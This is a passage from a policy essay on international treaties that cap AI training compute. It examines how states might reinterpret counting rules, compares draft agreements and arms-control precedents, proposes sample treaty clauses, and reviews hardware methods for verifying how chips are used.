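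The objection to splitting a training run is stronger in substance, since a good-faith reader would not accept that pausing between runs avoids the cap. Monitors would also be watching a large cluster, so the government would have to defend the series of runs openly.

### What resists rereading

Prior approval is the draft's best protection. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. A government therefore can't act on its own count and wait for protests, unless it claims that the run is below 10²². The parties have to argue before the training starts, when it is easier to stop.

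Approvals could also change what the text means. If the inspectors approved runs for two years without counting attempts, both governments would have created a shared practice, which carries considerable weight under the Vienna rules. Inspectors could therefore weaken the cap permanently even if they only meant to be accommodating.

The draft also removes most arguments about purpose. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity", a capability nobody can safely test. If a party develops AI without the Technical Body's authorisation and in violation of the training limits, the other parties must presume that it aims at superintelligence. India could call its explosion peaceful, and the Soviet Union could say that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking space objects. Under the draft, a developer over the limit could not avoid this presumption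 by describing its model as a research tool.

The presumption does not help decide whether the developer is over the limit. It applies only if both conditions hold, so a government whose count stays below the cap can deny that it applies. The draft also has no rule on whether a party may rebut the presumption. When the United States loosened its limits on drone exports, Ford argued that an exporter could overcome the missile regime's presumption of refusal, and a lawyer could argue the same about the presumption in this draft.

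Exemptions are much tighter than in the Council of Europe's convention. Only the Technical Body can grant them, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and either council member can block one. States cannot exceed the training limits on national security grounds. Military and intelligence sites may get less intrusive verification, but the coalition still has to check how their chips are used.

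The restrictions on research are looser. They cover work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, and they leave out research on specific applications such as scientific discovery. A government could claim that much of its research falls under that exception. To deal with this, the draft lets a Research Controls division "interpret and clarify" the categories. No other article expressly lets anyone interpret its terms, so the division could rule on what counts as restricted research but not on what counts as a training run. The Technical Body can change technical definitions, but any council member can veto a change.

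### A veto over one's own case

The Director-General can lower a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. This power addresses a weakness of compute limits, which is that the computation needed for a given ability falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. If the ban on research failed to slow this decline, then after one year a lawful training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce the abilities that had previously taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

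An emergency change lasts only thirty days unless the council approves it, and either member can refuse. The text leaves open whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on the thirty-first day, and whether a member could strike it down sooner. The council's general veto covers all decisions of the Technical Body, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after thirty days. A government that wanted to keep the old threshold would rely on the general veto to block the change immediately, and its opponents would argue that the emergency clause makes it wait thirty days.

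The same veto protects a council member accused of a violation. Suppose the United States objects that China has run the invented programme without counting the attempts. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify its position within five days. It answers that attempts are inference. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which needs the council's consensus, and China refuses. The United States then asks the council to find a violation, and China refuses again. The United States could block a Chinese complaint in the same way. The draft has no rule that makes an accused member step aside, and it does not send disputes to a court.

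The draft requires consensus for "proactive" council decisions, so an accuser could try to get round the veto by arguing that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and needs only a majority. This would not help while the council has two members, because a majority of two is both of them. It might help if the council grew, but the draft has no voting rule for decisions that are not proactive.

This design rests on the assumption that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that both would insist on control. The veto also stops either country from loosening the thresholds alone, and two governments can agree on an update more easily than the 35 members of the missile regime. To make up for deadlock, the Technical Body must give both countries all the information it holds, and each runs its own verification. This keeps both governments well informed about the facts, but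 each can still interpret the law for itself.

That freedom is risky because the draft lets a party take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies a party must first try measures such as sanctions. The council reviews the action, but a council member that used force could veto a finding against itself.

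In the invented programme, a government that counts the attempts could conclude that the developer broke the cap, that the presumption applies, and that the draft permits force if milder measures fail. The government hosting the developer would sincerely believe it had obeyed the agreement. American officials who overestimated Soviet nuclear tests made unfair accusations. Under this draft, a similar disagreement over measurement could give a government a legal argument for an attack.

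### An expensive exit

A party may leave the agreement if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the ABM Treaty. It must give twelve months' notice, which is long for an arms control treaty but not unusual for treaties in general. Unusually, the party must also give up or destroy every covered chip cluster and its equipment for making advanced chips during those twelve months. The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". After leaving, the country remains exposed to Protective Actions.

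Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They want to stop a country from using the agreement to build up its chip industry and then racing ahead. But the terms penalize leaving so heavily that a dissatisfied government has a strong reason to stay and reinterpret the agreement instead. By staying, it would keep its chips, the information that other parties must share, and, if it sat on the council, its seat and veto. Under the model set out earlier, the draft greatly increases the penalty for withdrawal but does much less to increase the penalty for reinterpretation.

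A great power might avoid the consequences of withdrawing anyway. It could give notice, refuse to hand over its chips and challenge the others to act. The draft's notes acknowledge this problem, citing the failure of sanctions to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments would at least know that such a country was leaving, whereas a quiet change in how it counts might not alert them.

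For a modest breach, a state may also find it easier to cheat secretly than to reinterpret the treaty or withdraw from it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can detect most unhidden facilities with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. By Scher and colleagues' calculations, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days. Reinterpretation would appeal more to a government whose programme is too large to hide, or whose companies want to sell the resulting model openly.

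### Other ways to decide

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, has nearly the same definitions and caps but a very different council. The council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. An accused government has only one vote, so it can't block an inspection or a finding alone. A majority can also keep an emergency threshold in force.

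This council could settle the counting dispute even if a party objected. It would have a firmer legal basis than the states that outvoted Russia on chemical aerosols in 2021, because the parties would have agreed in advance to accept majority decisions on thresholds and violations. But it would be difficult to persuade the United States and China to join a treaty under which eight other governments could rule against them.

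That draft is weaker on approvals. A reported training run counts as approved after thirty days unless the new agency responds or gives notice that it needs more time. A developer could describe its programme using the narrowest count, hope that the agency is too busy to notice the problem, and later cite the silence as consent. The draft by Scher and colleagues prevents this by requiring written approval.

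Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. It leaves the threshold and the method of calculating it to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. A model above the threshold must pass audits, and states must pause its development if the institutes find the risk unacceptable. A government gains less by reinterpreting the threshold than it would under an outright ban, because a developer that exceeds the threshold may still be allowed to continue.

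But most of these institutes belong to national governments, and the proposal does not explain what happens if they disagree. The American institute might leave attempts out of the count while the British one includes them. At the time of the proposal, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work. "Unacceptable" risk is also a matter of judgement, and states remain responsible for enforcing a pause. A government could accept its own institute's lenient finding and reject a stricter foreign one.

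Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only four specify compute thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the plan *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Post-training | Computing speed banned above |
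|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | No separate limit | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate limit | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The invented programme, at 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP with everything included, would be legal under the other three, but a larger programme would raise the same questions about attempts and synthetic data. The licence that Miotti and colleagues propose for post-training depends on whether a change increases capability, so states could dispute what counts as an increase instead of how to count FLOP.

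A limit on computing speed, by contrast, depends on what the hardware can do, so a government gains nothing by relabelling training as inference. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a cluster would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the speed limit supports the cap on total operations even if the parties disagree about the count. At 10²⁰, it would need less than four months, and the speed limit would support the cap much less. A government could still argue about where one cluster ends and another begins. Koopmanschap and Barten do not study how such disputes would be settled, though they point out that these institutional questions determine whether enforcement works in practice.

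### When the limits may loosen

A party that wants more freedom could also claim that it is time to relax the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for this in their discussion, including an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but they did not write them into the articles. The draft has no end date, and loosening it requires the council's consent, so neither government can declare on its own that the conditions have been met.

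Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined such conditions in July 2026. The paper calls a condition for raising the compute cap a relaxation condition and grades seven types by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties used them. Finke puts accuracy first. Three of the grades illustrate the problem:

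| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |

A fixed end date for limits on AI is unambiguous, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better guide to when the limits should end, but a government that wants larger models has a reason to declare that progress sufficient. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose, and others to try to keep the limits after they have become unnecessary.

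The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents looks too generous. Finke concedes that it may be unclear whether to attribute harm to an AI system, its user or its manufacturer, and the United States and China have not published a definition of an incident. Finke also warns that someone could cause incidents deliberately to prevent relaxation.

Finke proposes postponing the choice. The compute cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to accept those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. No single government could impose its own view that AI had become safe. But the recommendation is unclear about what happens if some parties want an extension and others do not. Because Finke first recommends that the agreement end after five years, a party that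 wanted to escape the cap could argue that it expires unless the parties jointly decide to extend it.

During the five years, a party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke includes this clause in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, so a party could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

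This exit is easier than the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which takes twelve months and requires the surrender of chips. It should reduce the temptation to reinterpret the cap, because a dissatisfied government can lawfully leave instead. But the remaining parties get less warning. Finke based the four-month notice period on what a departing state needs to keep its lead, not on the time the others would need to respond. A country that kept its data centres throughout that period could start a run above the cap on the day its obligations ended.

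## Clauses, consultative bodies and responses for an AI agreement

Finke's four-month exit would reduce the temptation to reinterpret a compute cap, but it would let a dissatisfied country quickly escape the cap altogether. Drafters can also make reinterpretation slower, more visible and more damaging to the state that attempts it. This section uses a hypothetical agreement in which the United States, China and a dozen other states limit the computation used to train any one model to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its clauses are invented to show how drafters could deal with problems from earlier treaties.

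### Defining training and counting it

> "Training computation" means all computation that a developer performs to set or change a model's parameters, whatever the developer calls it. Annex A gives examples and counting methods, but an activity not listed there still counts if it meets this definition.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds create duties for training but none for inference, so a party has much to gain by calling its work inference. The definition therefore depends on the computation's purpose. The final words of the clause block the kind of argument Sofaer made about the ABM Treaty, that a list of examples is the whole rule.

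Researchers already use formulas that could go into the annex. The usual estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token for updating a model and, according to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), about two for generating text. A developer that generates *R* attempts for each one it trains on therefore uses *R*/3 times as much computation on generation as on updates. The developer in the earlier example used six times as much on attempts as on updates, which corresponds to 18 attempts for each one it trained on. If that number were 100, a rule that counted only updates would miss 97 per cent of the total computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the computation used to generate attempts, update the model and evaluate the attempts with a reference model.

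An annex can also measure computation by hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reach. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this method, which comes from an annex to the EU's AI guidelines. The models' developers included in their count 32 chips used only to score reinforcement-learning attempts. If those chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in ten days. Relabelling is harder under this method because it covers everything the chips do. But the average share of top speed is open to dispute, and a developer that reported 30 per cent instead of 40 would cut its total by a quarter. The annex should require both methods and use the higher result.

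The definition might be too broad, because developers also train on conversations with customers, and a hostile government could claim that the computation behind every past conversation counts. The annex can address this by distinguishing work according to who started it, so that text the developer requested for training counts but answers to customers do not. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts customers' requests, which arrive from outside, with reinforcement learning, in which the trainer launches the work, selects the tasks and often decides how many attempts to make at each.

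### Keeping the stricter reading in force

> If Parties disagree about whether an activity counts towards a limit, every Party shall count it until they agree otherwise.

This standstill clause would have turned the Reagan administration's voluntary restraint under the ABM Treaty into a duty. It also changes who benefits from deadlock. The Soviet Union kept its Krasnoyarsk radar while the Standing Consultative Commission failed to agree about it, but under a standstill clause the party that wants more freedom has to persuade the others.

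A country that has fallen behind could abuse the clause by claiming that its rival's ordinary service to customers counts as training. The claim would also bind the country's own companies, but that is a weak deterrent if the rival has far more customers. Drafters could therefore specify that a stricter reading lapses after 180 days if a technical panel finds no support for it in the definition or the annex.

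> A Party that intends to apply a new reading or counting method shall notify the other Parties at least 90 days before it acts.

America's allies and Congress had no warning before McFarlane announced the broad reading on television. A government can avoid a duty to notify by denying that its reading is new, much as Ford maintained that the missile regime had always left room for drone exports. To prevent this, the agreement should also require every party to file its counting method each year. A change would then show up as a difference between two of the government's own filings.

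### Recording what the parties meant

> Within 60 days of signature, the Parties shall publish a joint record of the questions they asked about the meaning of terms and the answers they agreed on.

Karpov's assurance about "present or future components" survived only in secret American reports. Negotiators could still bargain frankly in private, because the joint record would contain only agreed answers, without the offers and arguments that led to them. The parties could keep sensitive examples, such as those involving secret programmes, in a sealed annex that both hold.

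> No Party shall ratify this Agreement until its law forbids its government from adopting a less restrictive reading of it without the consent of the body that approved ratification.

The clause is modeled on the condition that the US Senate attached to the INF Treaty. It would bind the United States more than China, because China's legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party's leaders. The Senate accepted a similar imbalance in 1988, when it adopted its condition to protect its own role and asked for no Soviet equivalent. American negotiators could still reasonably ask for better access for inspectors in return for accepting the greater constraint.

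### Updating the threshold on a schedule

> Each January, and within 30 days of any Party's request, the technical panel shall publish a threshold calculated by the formula in Annex B. The threshold takes effect 30 days after publication unless the Parties reject it by consensus.

The United States spent more than two years trying to amend the missile regime before it reinterpreted the drone rule. Under this clause, a party with a good case that the threshold is outdated gets a new one in 60 days, but must wait 90 days before acting on a new interpretation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests recalibrating the threshold using tests of what models can do.

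Governments may resist because the threshold would have to fall quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the threshold must fall just as fast to keep abilities constant. It would drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and to about 1.2 × 10²² after four. A company could build a data centre for training runs that soon became illegal. Legislatures would also hesitate to approve limits they had not seen, but they could approve the formula in advance, along with a maximum change per year and a rule that lets developers finish runs the inspectors have already approved.

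The schedule doesn't help a government that wants to train larger models, because the formula will usually lower the cap. That government still has to win consensus for a higher cap, leave the agreement or reinterpret the text. The schedule also can't help if training computation stops being a useful measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more from computation at the time of use.

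### Limiting the national-security exemption

Trade law provides the best evidence on security exemptions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a "war or other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about whether this exemption is self-judging, meaning that only the state invoking it may decide whether it applies.

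*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (April 2019) was the first WTO panel ruling on whether a panel can review a member's security claim. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods in transit through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no such power, and the United States, a third party in the case, also called the matter "non-justiciable". The panel rejected both arguments. It held that a member has some freedom to define its security interests and decide how to protect them, but that a panel must determine objectively whether a war or emergency exists. The negotiating history supported this reading, since the drafters had listed the qualifying circumstances to prevent abuse.

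The panel also lightly reviewed the member's own judgement. A member has to act in good faith and can't relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and its measure must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility". Russia passed this test and won the case because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, doubted that the United States would comply if a panel applied similar reasoning to its own tariffs.

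That test came in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about the US tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, imposed in 2018. In the Chinese case, the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency, so the exemption did not apply (WTO, 2022). The Office of the US Trade Representative answered that the United States would keep the tariffs and would not let WTO panels make decisions about its "essential security" (USTR, 2022). China replied that the exemption was no "safe harbour" for unilateralism (Kanth, 2022, *WTO panel rules against unilateral US steel and aluminum tariffs*).

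The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case. The body had lacked a quorum since December 2019 because Washington was blocking appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The law firm Wiley concluded in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely.

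In March 2026, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to adopt the opposite interpretation. Each state would decide for itself what its security required and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel could only note that the state had invoked the exemption. The ministerial conference that month ended in impasse and did not take up the American reform agenda, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

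Administrations of both parties have rejected outside review, so an AI agreement that let a tribunal judge security claims would probably fail in Washington. But the Biden administration had suggested a way around the problem in December 2024, as *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) recalls. A member hurt by a security measure could seek compensation, or "rebalancing", without asking anyone to decide whether the measure was justified. An AI agreement could adapt this idea:

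> A Party may not exempt any training run from a limit, but it may exempt a named site from inspection if it considers this necessary for its essential security. Another Party may then suspend an equivalent inspection duty towards it without disputing its reasons.

Nobody has to judge the security claim under this clause, and invoking the exemption puts a government at a disadvantage. The ABM Treaty and New START limited weapons that governments considered vital and dealt with extreme cases by allowing withdrawal. They are precedents for a cap with no exception, though governments will object that they can't accept one when national survival may be at stake. The greater danger is that each exemption would provoke another until hardly any sites remained open. The parties could limit the number of exempt sites and require each government to declare how many chips they contain.

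### Who should hear a dispute

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that Washington and Moscow resolved disputes under the first START treaty partly through a consultative commission. But such bodies usually decide by consensus when the parties are rivals, so a government that doesn't want an answer can prevent one. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness.

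A majority vote that excludes the party concerned would remove this veto. It makes no sense in a two-member body, because the accuser would be the only judge. The body needs enough other members to make the result credible. They could be chosen the way the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses its 35-member board, with 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election.

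Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such votes on its AI programmes. The American response to the WTO rulings is strong evidence that the United States would object, and China's vote against the 2021 decision on chemical aerosols and its later complaints about voting suggest that it would too. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council takes votes and whose members can't refuse a challenge inspection. But they accepted those rules for weapons they had agreed to give up, and they are still competing over AI.

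The remaining option is a panel of technical experts whose findings are not binding but are published automatically. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests something similar for sensitive verification questions, a jointly trusted panel that would protect its methods but release its conclusions and how uncertain they are. In a dispute over what the agreement means, the panel could establish how many operations a developer used and whether their output went into training. The governments would decide whether that violated the agreement.

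The United States might object even to this. In its March 2026 paper, it insisted that the WTO's secretariat is an administrative body and suggested guidance to keep its staff from "interpreting or pronouncing on Members' obligations". A panel limited to facts and arithmetic, with members appointed by the parties, would address much of that objection. China would want as many seats as the United States and a chair from a third country. If either government could block publication, the panel would add little to what the old confidential commissions offered.

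An AI agreement also needs a way to start an inquiry. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They report that states have not used formal challenge inspections against suspected violators backed by a great power, and they recommend automatic inspections when monitoring equipment detects an anomaly. Automatic inspections would also spare small countries from having to accuse the United States or China.

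The most acceptable design is probably a consensus commission combined with a public advisory panel. The standstill clause makes the veto less harmful, because a deadlock leaves the stricter reading in place. The text should also state the status of each finding. For example, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act states that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

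### How the other parties can respond

> No Party accepts another Party's reading by remaining silent, by continuing to perform its own duties or by continuing inspections.

This clause protects non-defecting parties that want to keep the agreement alive. They should still object in writing, since a dated objection shows other governments what the original reading was. From there they can increase the pressure in steps:

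| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal objection within 14 days | Puts the original reading on record | The other party can ignore it |
| Extra inspections and a public finding by the panel | Establishes the facts | Inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets |
| Matching suspension of one specific duty | Takes away the other party's advantage | Each side may answer the other's suspension |
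| Limits on the supply of chips | Slows the next programme | Has little effect on chips already delivered |

The agreement should expressly authorise matching. After the United States imposed its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2018, China retaliated with tariffs of its own. In August 2023 a WTO panel ruled against the Chinese tariffs, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. China had successfully challenged the American tariffs and still lost the case about its response. A clause could prevent that result:

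> If a Party acts on a disputed reading, another Party may suspend the same duty or a related inspection duty, but only to the extent the technical panel has measured. The suspension ends after 60 days unless the suspending Party renews it.

A limited response in kind need not end an agreement at once. After Russia stopped New START inspections and suspended its participation, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023. Wasil and colleagues note that both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems. Without inspections, however, neither could fully confirm the other's compliance.

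The risk is still serious. In the Open Skies dispute, matching did not lead Russia to change either of its readings of the treaty, and the United States and Russia both eventually left. Governments also tend to respond with a little more than they have measured, to allow for uncertainty. If each side adds a margin of 20 per cent when it matches, an initial overrun of 15 per cent of the cap grows to 31 per cent after four exchanges. Tying the response to the panel's figure would prevent this growth.

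Matching a breach of a compute cap is also dangerous, unlike matching a tariff, because if one country trains a model that the agreement was meant to prevent and its rival responds by training another, there are two such models. Suspending an inspection duty first would be safer, although inspectors would then see less. A government could also announce that it will exceed the cap on a fixed date unless the other party returns to compliance. The Soviet Union made a similar threat in 1989, when it warned that it might leave START if the United States tested under the broad reading.

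Doing nothing also has a downside. Other members of the missile regime did not match the American reading of 2020, and the exemption for slow drones grew within five years. The best argument for matching is that a government may never act on its new reading if it expects others to adopt the same one, as the naval guns dispute of the 1920s suggests.

Limits on chip supply would put more pressure on a large programme, but mainly the United States and its allies could apply them, because they control much of the supply. China would therefore see a treaty right to withhold chips as a penalty aimed at itself. The United States might do better to leave chip exports out of the agreement, so that it can restrict them without violating any obligation. Canada's experience with India's CIRUS reactor suggests that a threat to withhold supply is strongest before delivery.

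### Which readings monitoring could expose

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check what an AI chip is doing from the current it draws. A sensor clamped to a power cable of a single chip recorded the current during permitted work, and a program then flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings that contained prohibited training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within a few seconds. The method depends on a genuine recording of permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

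A power meter for a whole data centre may also work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had declared as inference but not otherwise disguised, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. They have not yet tested it on a real facility.

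These instruments can help catch a false statement about what chips are doing, but they can't resolve a dispute over what a word like "training" means. Kimpson and colleagues counted a recording as training only if it contained a complete update of the model's parameters. A model generating an attempt during reinforcement learning isn't being updated, so the chip's current would presumably look much like that of a chip answering customers. The researchers acknowledge that their meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself".

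Records of where the data went would help more with this question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for a secure check. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The records could show whether generated text went to customers. Cankaya and colleagues leave regulators to decide which work the rules should allow.

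Counters inside the chips could check the total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its computing power for inference when the whole facility is training one model. A secure log of operations would reveal this.

| A party's claim | Evidence that could test it | What the text still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
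| "This site only serves customers" | Current sensors and power meters | Whether small adjustments to a model are allowed |
| "These operations were inference" | Traffic records and training logs | Whether inference used for training counts |
| "The run stayed below the cap" | Counters in the chips and hardware records | Which operations belong to the run |
| "This is a security matter" | A power meter outside the site | Whether the exemption covers training |

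### A dispute over reinforcement learning, day by day

Suppose the invented agreement is in force and its drafters forgot to mention reinforcement-learning attempts in Annex A. The developer from the earlier example, this time in State A and without synthetic data, has used 8 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training and is about to begin reinforcement learning. Its programme will total 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the attempts are not counted, which is legal, and 11.5 × 10²³ if they are, which is 15 per cent over the cap. The reinforcement learning would take 35 days at 10²² FLOP a day, which requires only about 112 H100 chips by Scher and colleagues' figures.

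On day 1, State A notifies the other parties that it will no longer count attempts, because generating them does not change any parameters. The standstill clause applies immediately, so all parties have to keep counting them.

State B objects on day 8. It points out that the developer generates the attempts "in order to" change the parameters, and that an activity can count even if the annex omits it. Two other states support the objection. The rest say nothing, which State A can't treat as consent. State B also asks the technical panel to establish the facts.

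The panel spends the next month examining how the same developer trained its previous model, and it publishes its findings on day 45. It finds that generating attempts took six-sevenths of the computation in the reinforcement learning. The trainer launched every batch, and the model changed between batches. The traffic records show that none of the text went to customers. The panel does not say whether State A's reading is correct, but its findings make it hard to describe generating the attempts as ordinary inference.

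State A could ask for an early review of the threshold, but it doesn't, because the formula would probably lower the cap. On day 60 State B offers to let the developer finish this one model if State A agrees to add attempts to the annex. State B would accept a small, known overrun in return for a clearer rule. If State A accepts, the dispute ends and the text is better than before.

If State A refuses, its notice period ends on day 90 but the standstill continues. The developer may lawfully use another 2 × 10²³ FLOP before it reaches the cap, enough for 57 per cent of the planned reinforcement learning. If it starts on day 91 and does not stop at the cap, it reaches the cap at the end of day 110 and exceeds it on day 111.

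The chip counters reveal the breach that day. State B demands that the developer stop, offers talks and asks for extra inspections. On day 121 it closes one comparable site to State A's inspectors and announces that on day 151 it will let one of its own developers exceed the cap by the same measured amount. The developer in State A finishes the model on day 125. State B could then carry out its threat, which would create another model above the limit, or accept that the breach succeeded. It might also offer to drop the threat if State A locks the model away under joint supervision.

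The clauses therefore can't stop a determined government, but they do give the other parties 110 days' warning. Without the duty to notify, the developer could have started on day 1 and finished on day 35, ten days before the panel's findings. Daley similarly argues that a verification system provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

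### The case against relying on clauses

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. In their view, American law would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also think China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise instead.

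Careful wording does not prevent secret cheating, because a government that hides its training runs does not need to argue about what "training" means. Clear wording helps only after someone discovers the runs, by making it harder for the government to claim that the agreement had always allowed them.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is stronger for the use of finished models than for training, because a large training run needs many chips and a great deal of electricity and can last for weeks. They published their article in July 2026, before the experiments on current and power appeared. But those results come from a single chip and from simulations, so they do not show that inspectors could catch a state that used all its resources to hide a programme.

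Dodge and Hochberg also treat China as the source of the danger, but the United States reinterpreted the rules on naval guns, missile defence and drone exports. China would have at least as much reason as the United States to want a standstill clause. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also needs verification. They cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services, and they concede that enforcement of the current controls is far too weak.

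Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, supports an agreement that relies more on detection and penalties than on trust. The two governments would choose warning signs in advance and slow development when those signs appeared. Cheating would have to be easy enough to detect, and penalized heavily enough, that each side preferred to comply. Wagman's possible signs include "unusual increases in compute" and rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself. Both would need definitions, because a government that wanted to continue could argue that its increase was normal. Better monitoring would show the size of the increase but would not settle whether it was normal.

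Daley's history of nuclear verification raises a harder problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. These figures reflected how much uncertainty each government could accept rather than seismologists' calculations, and the two governments never agreed on a complete ban. Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds, with opponents presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that no agreement can work. Closer monitoring reduces the uncertainty but exposes more secrets, which gives the inspected government more reason to restrict access. The stricter clauses add to this problem because the panel needs training logs and traffic records to resolve a dispute about counting. Washington and Beijing might both prefer a vaguer agreement that requires them to reveal less.
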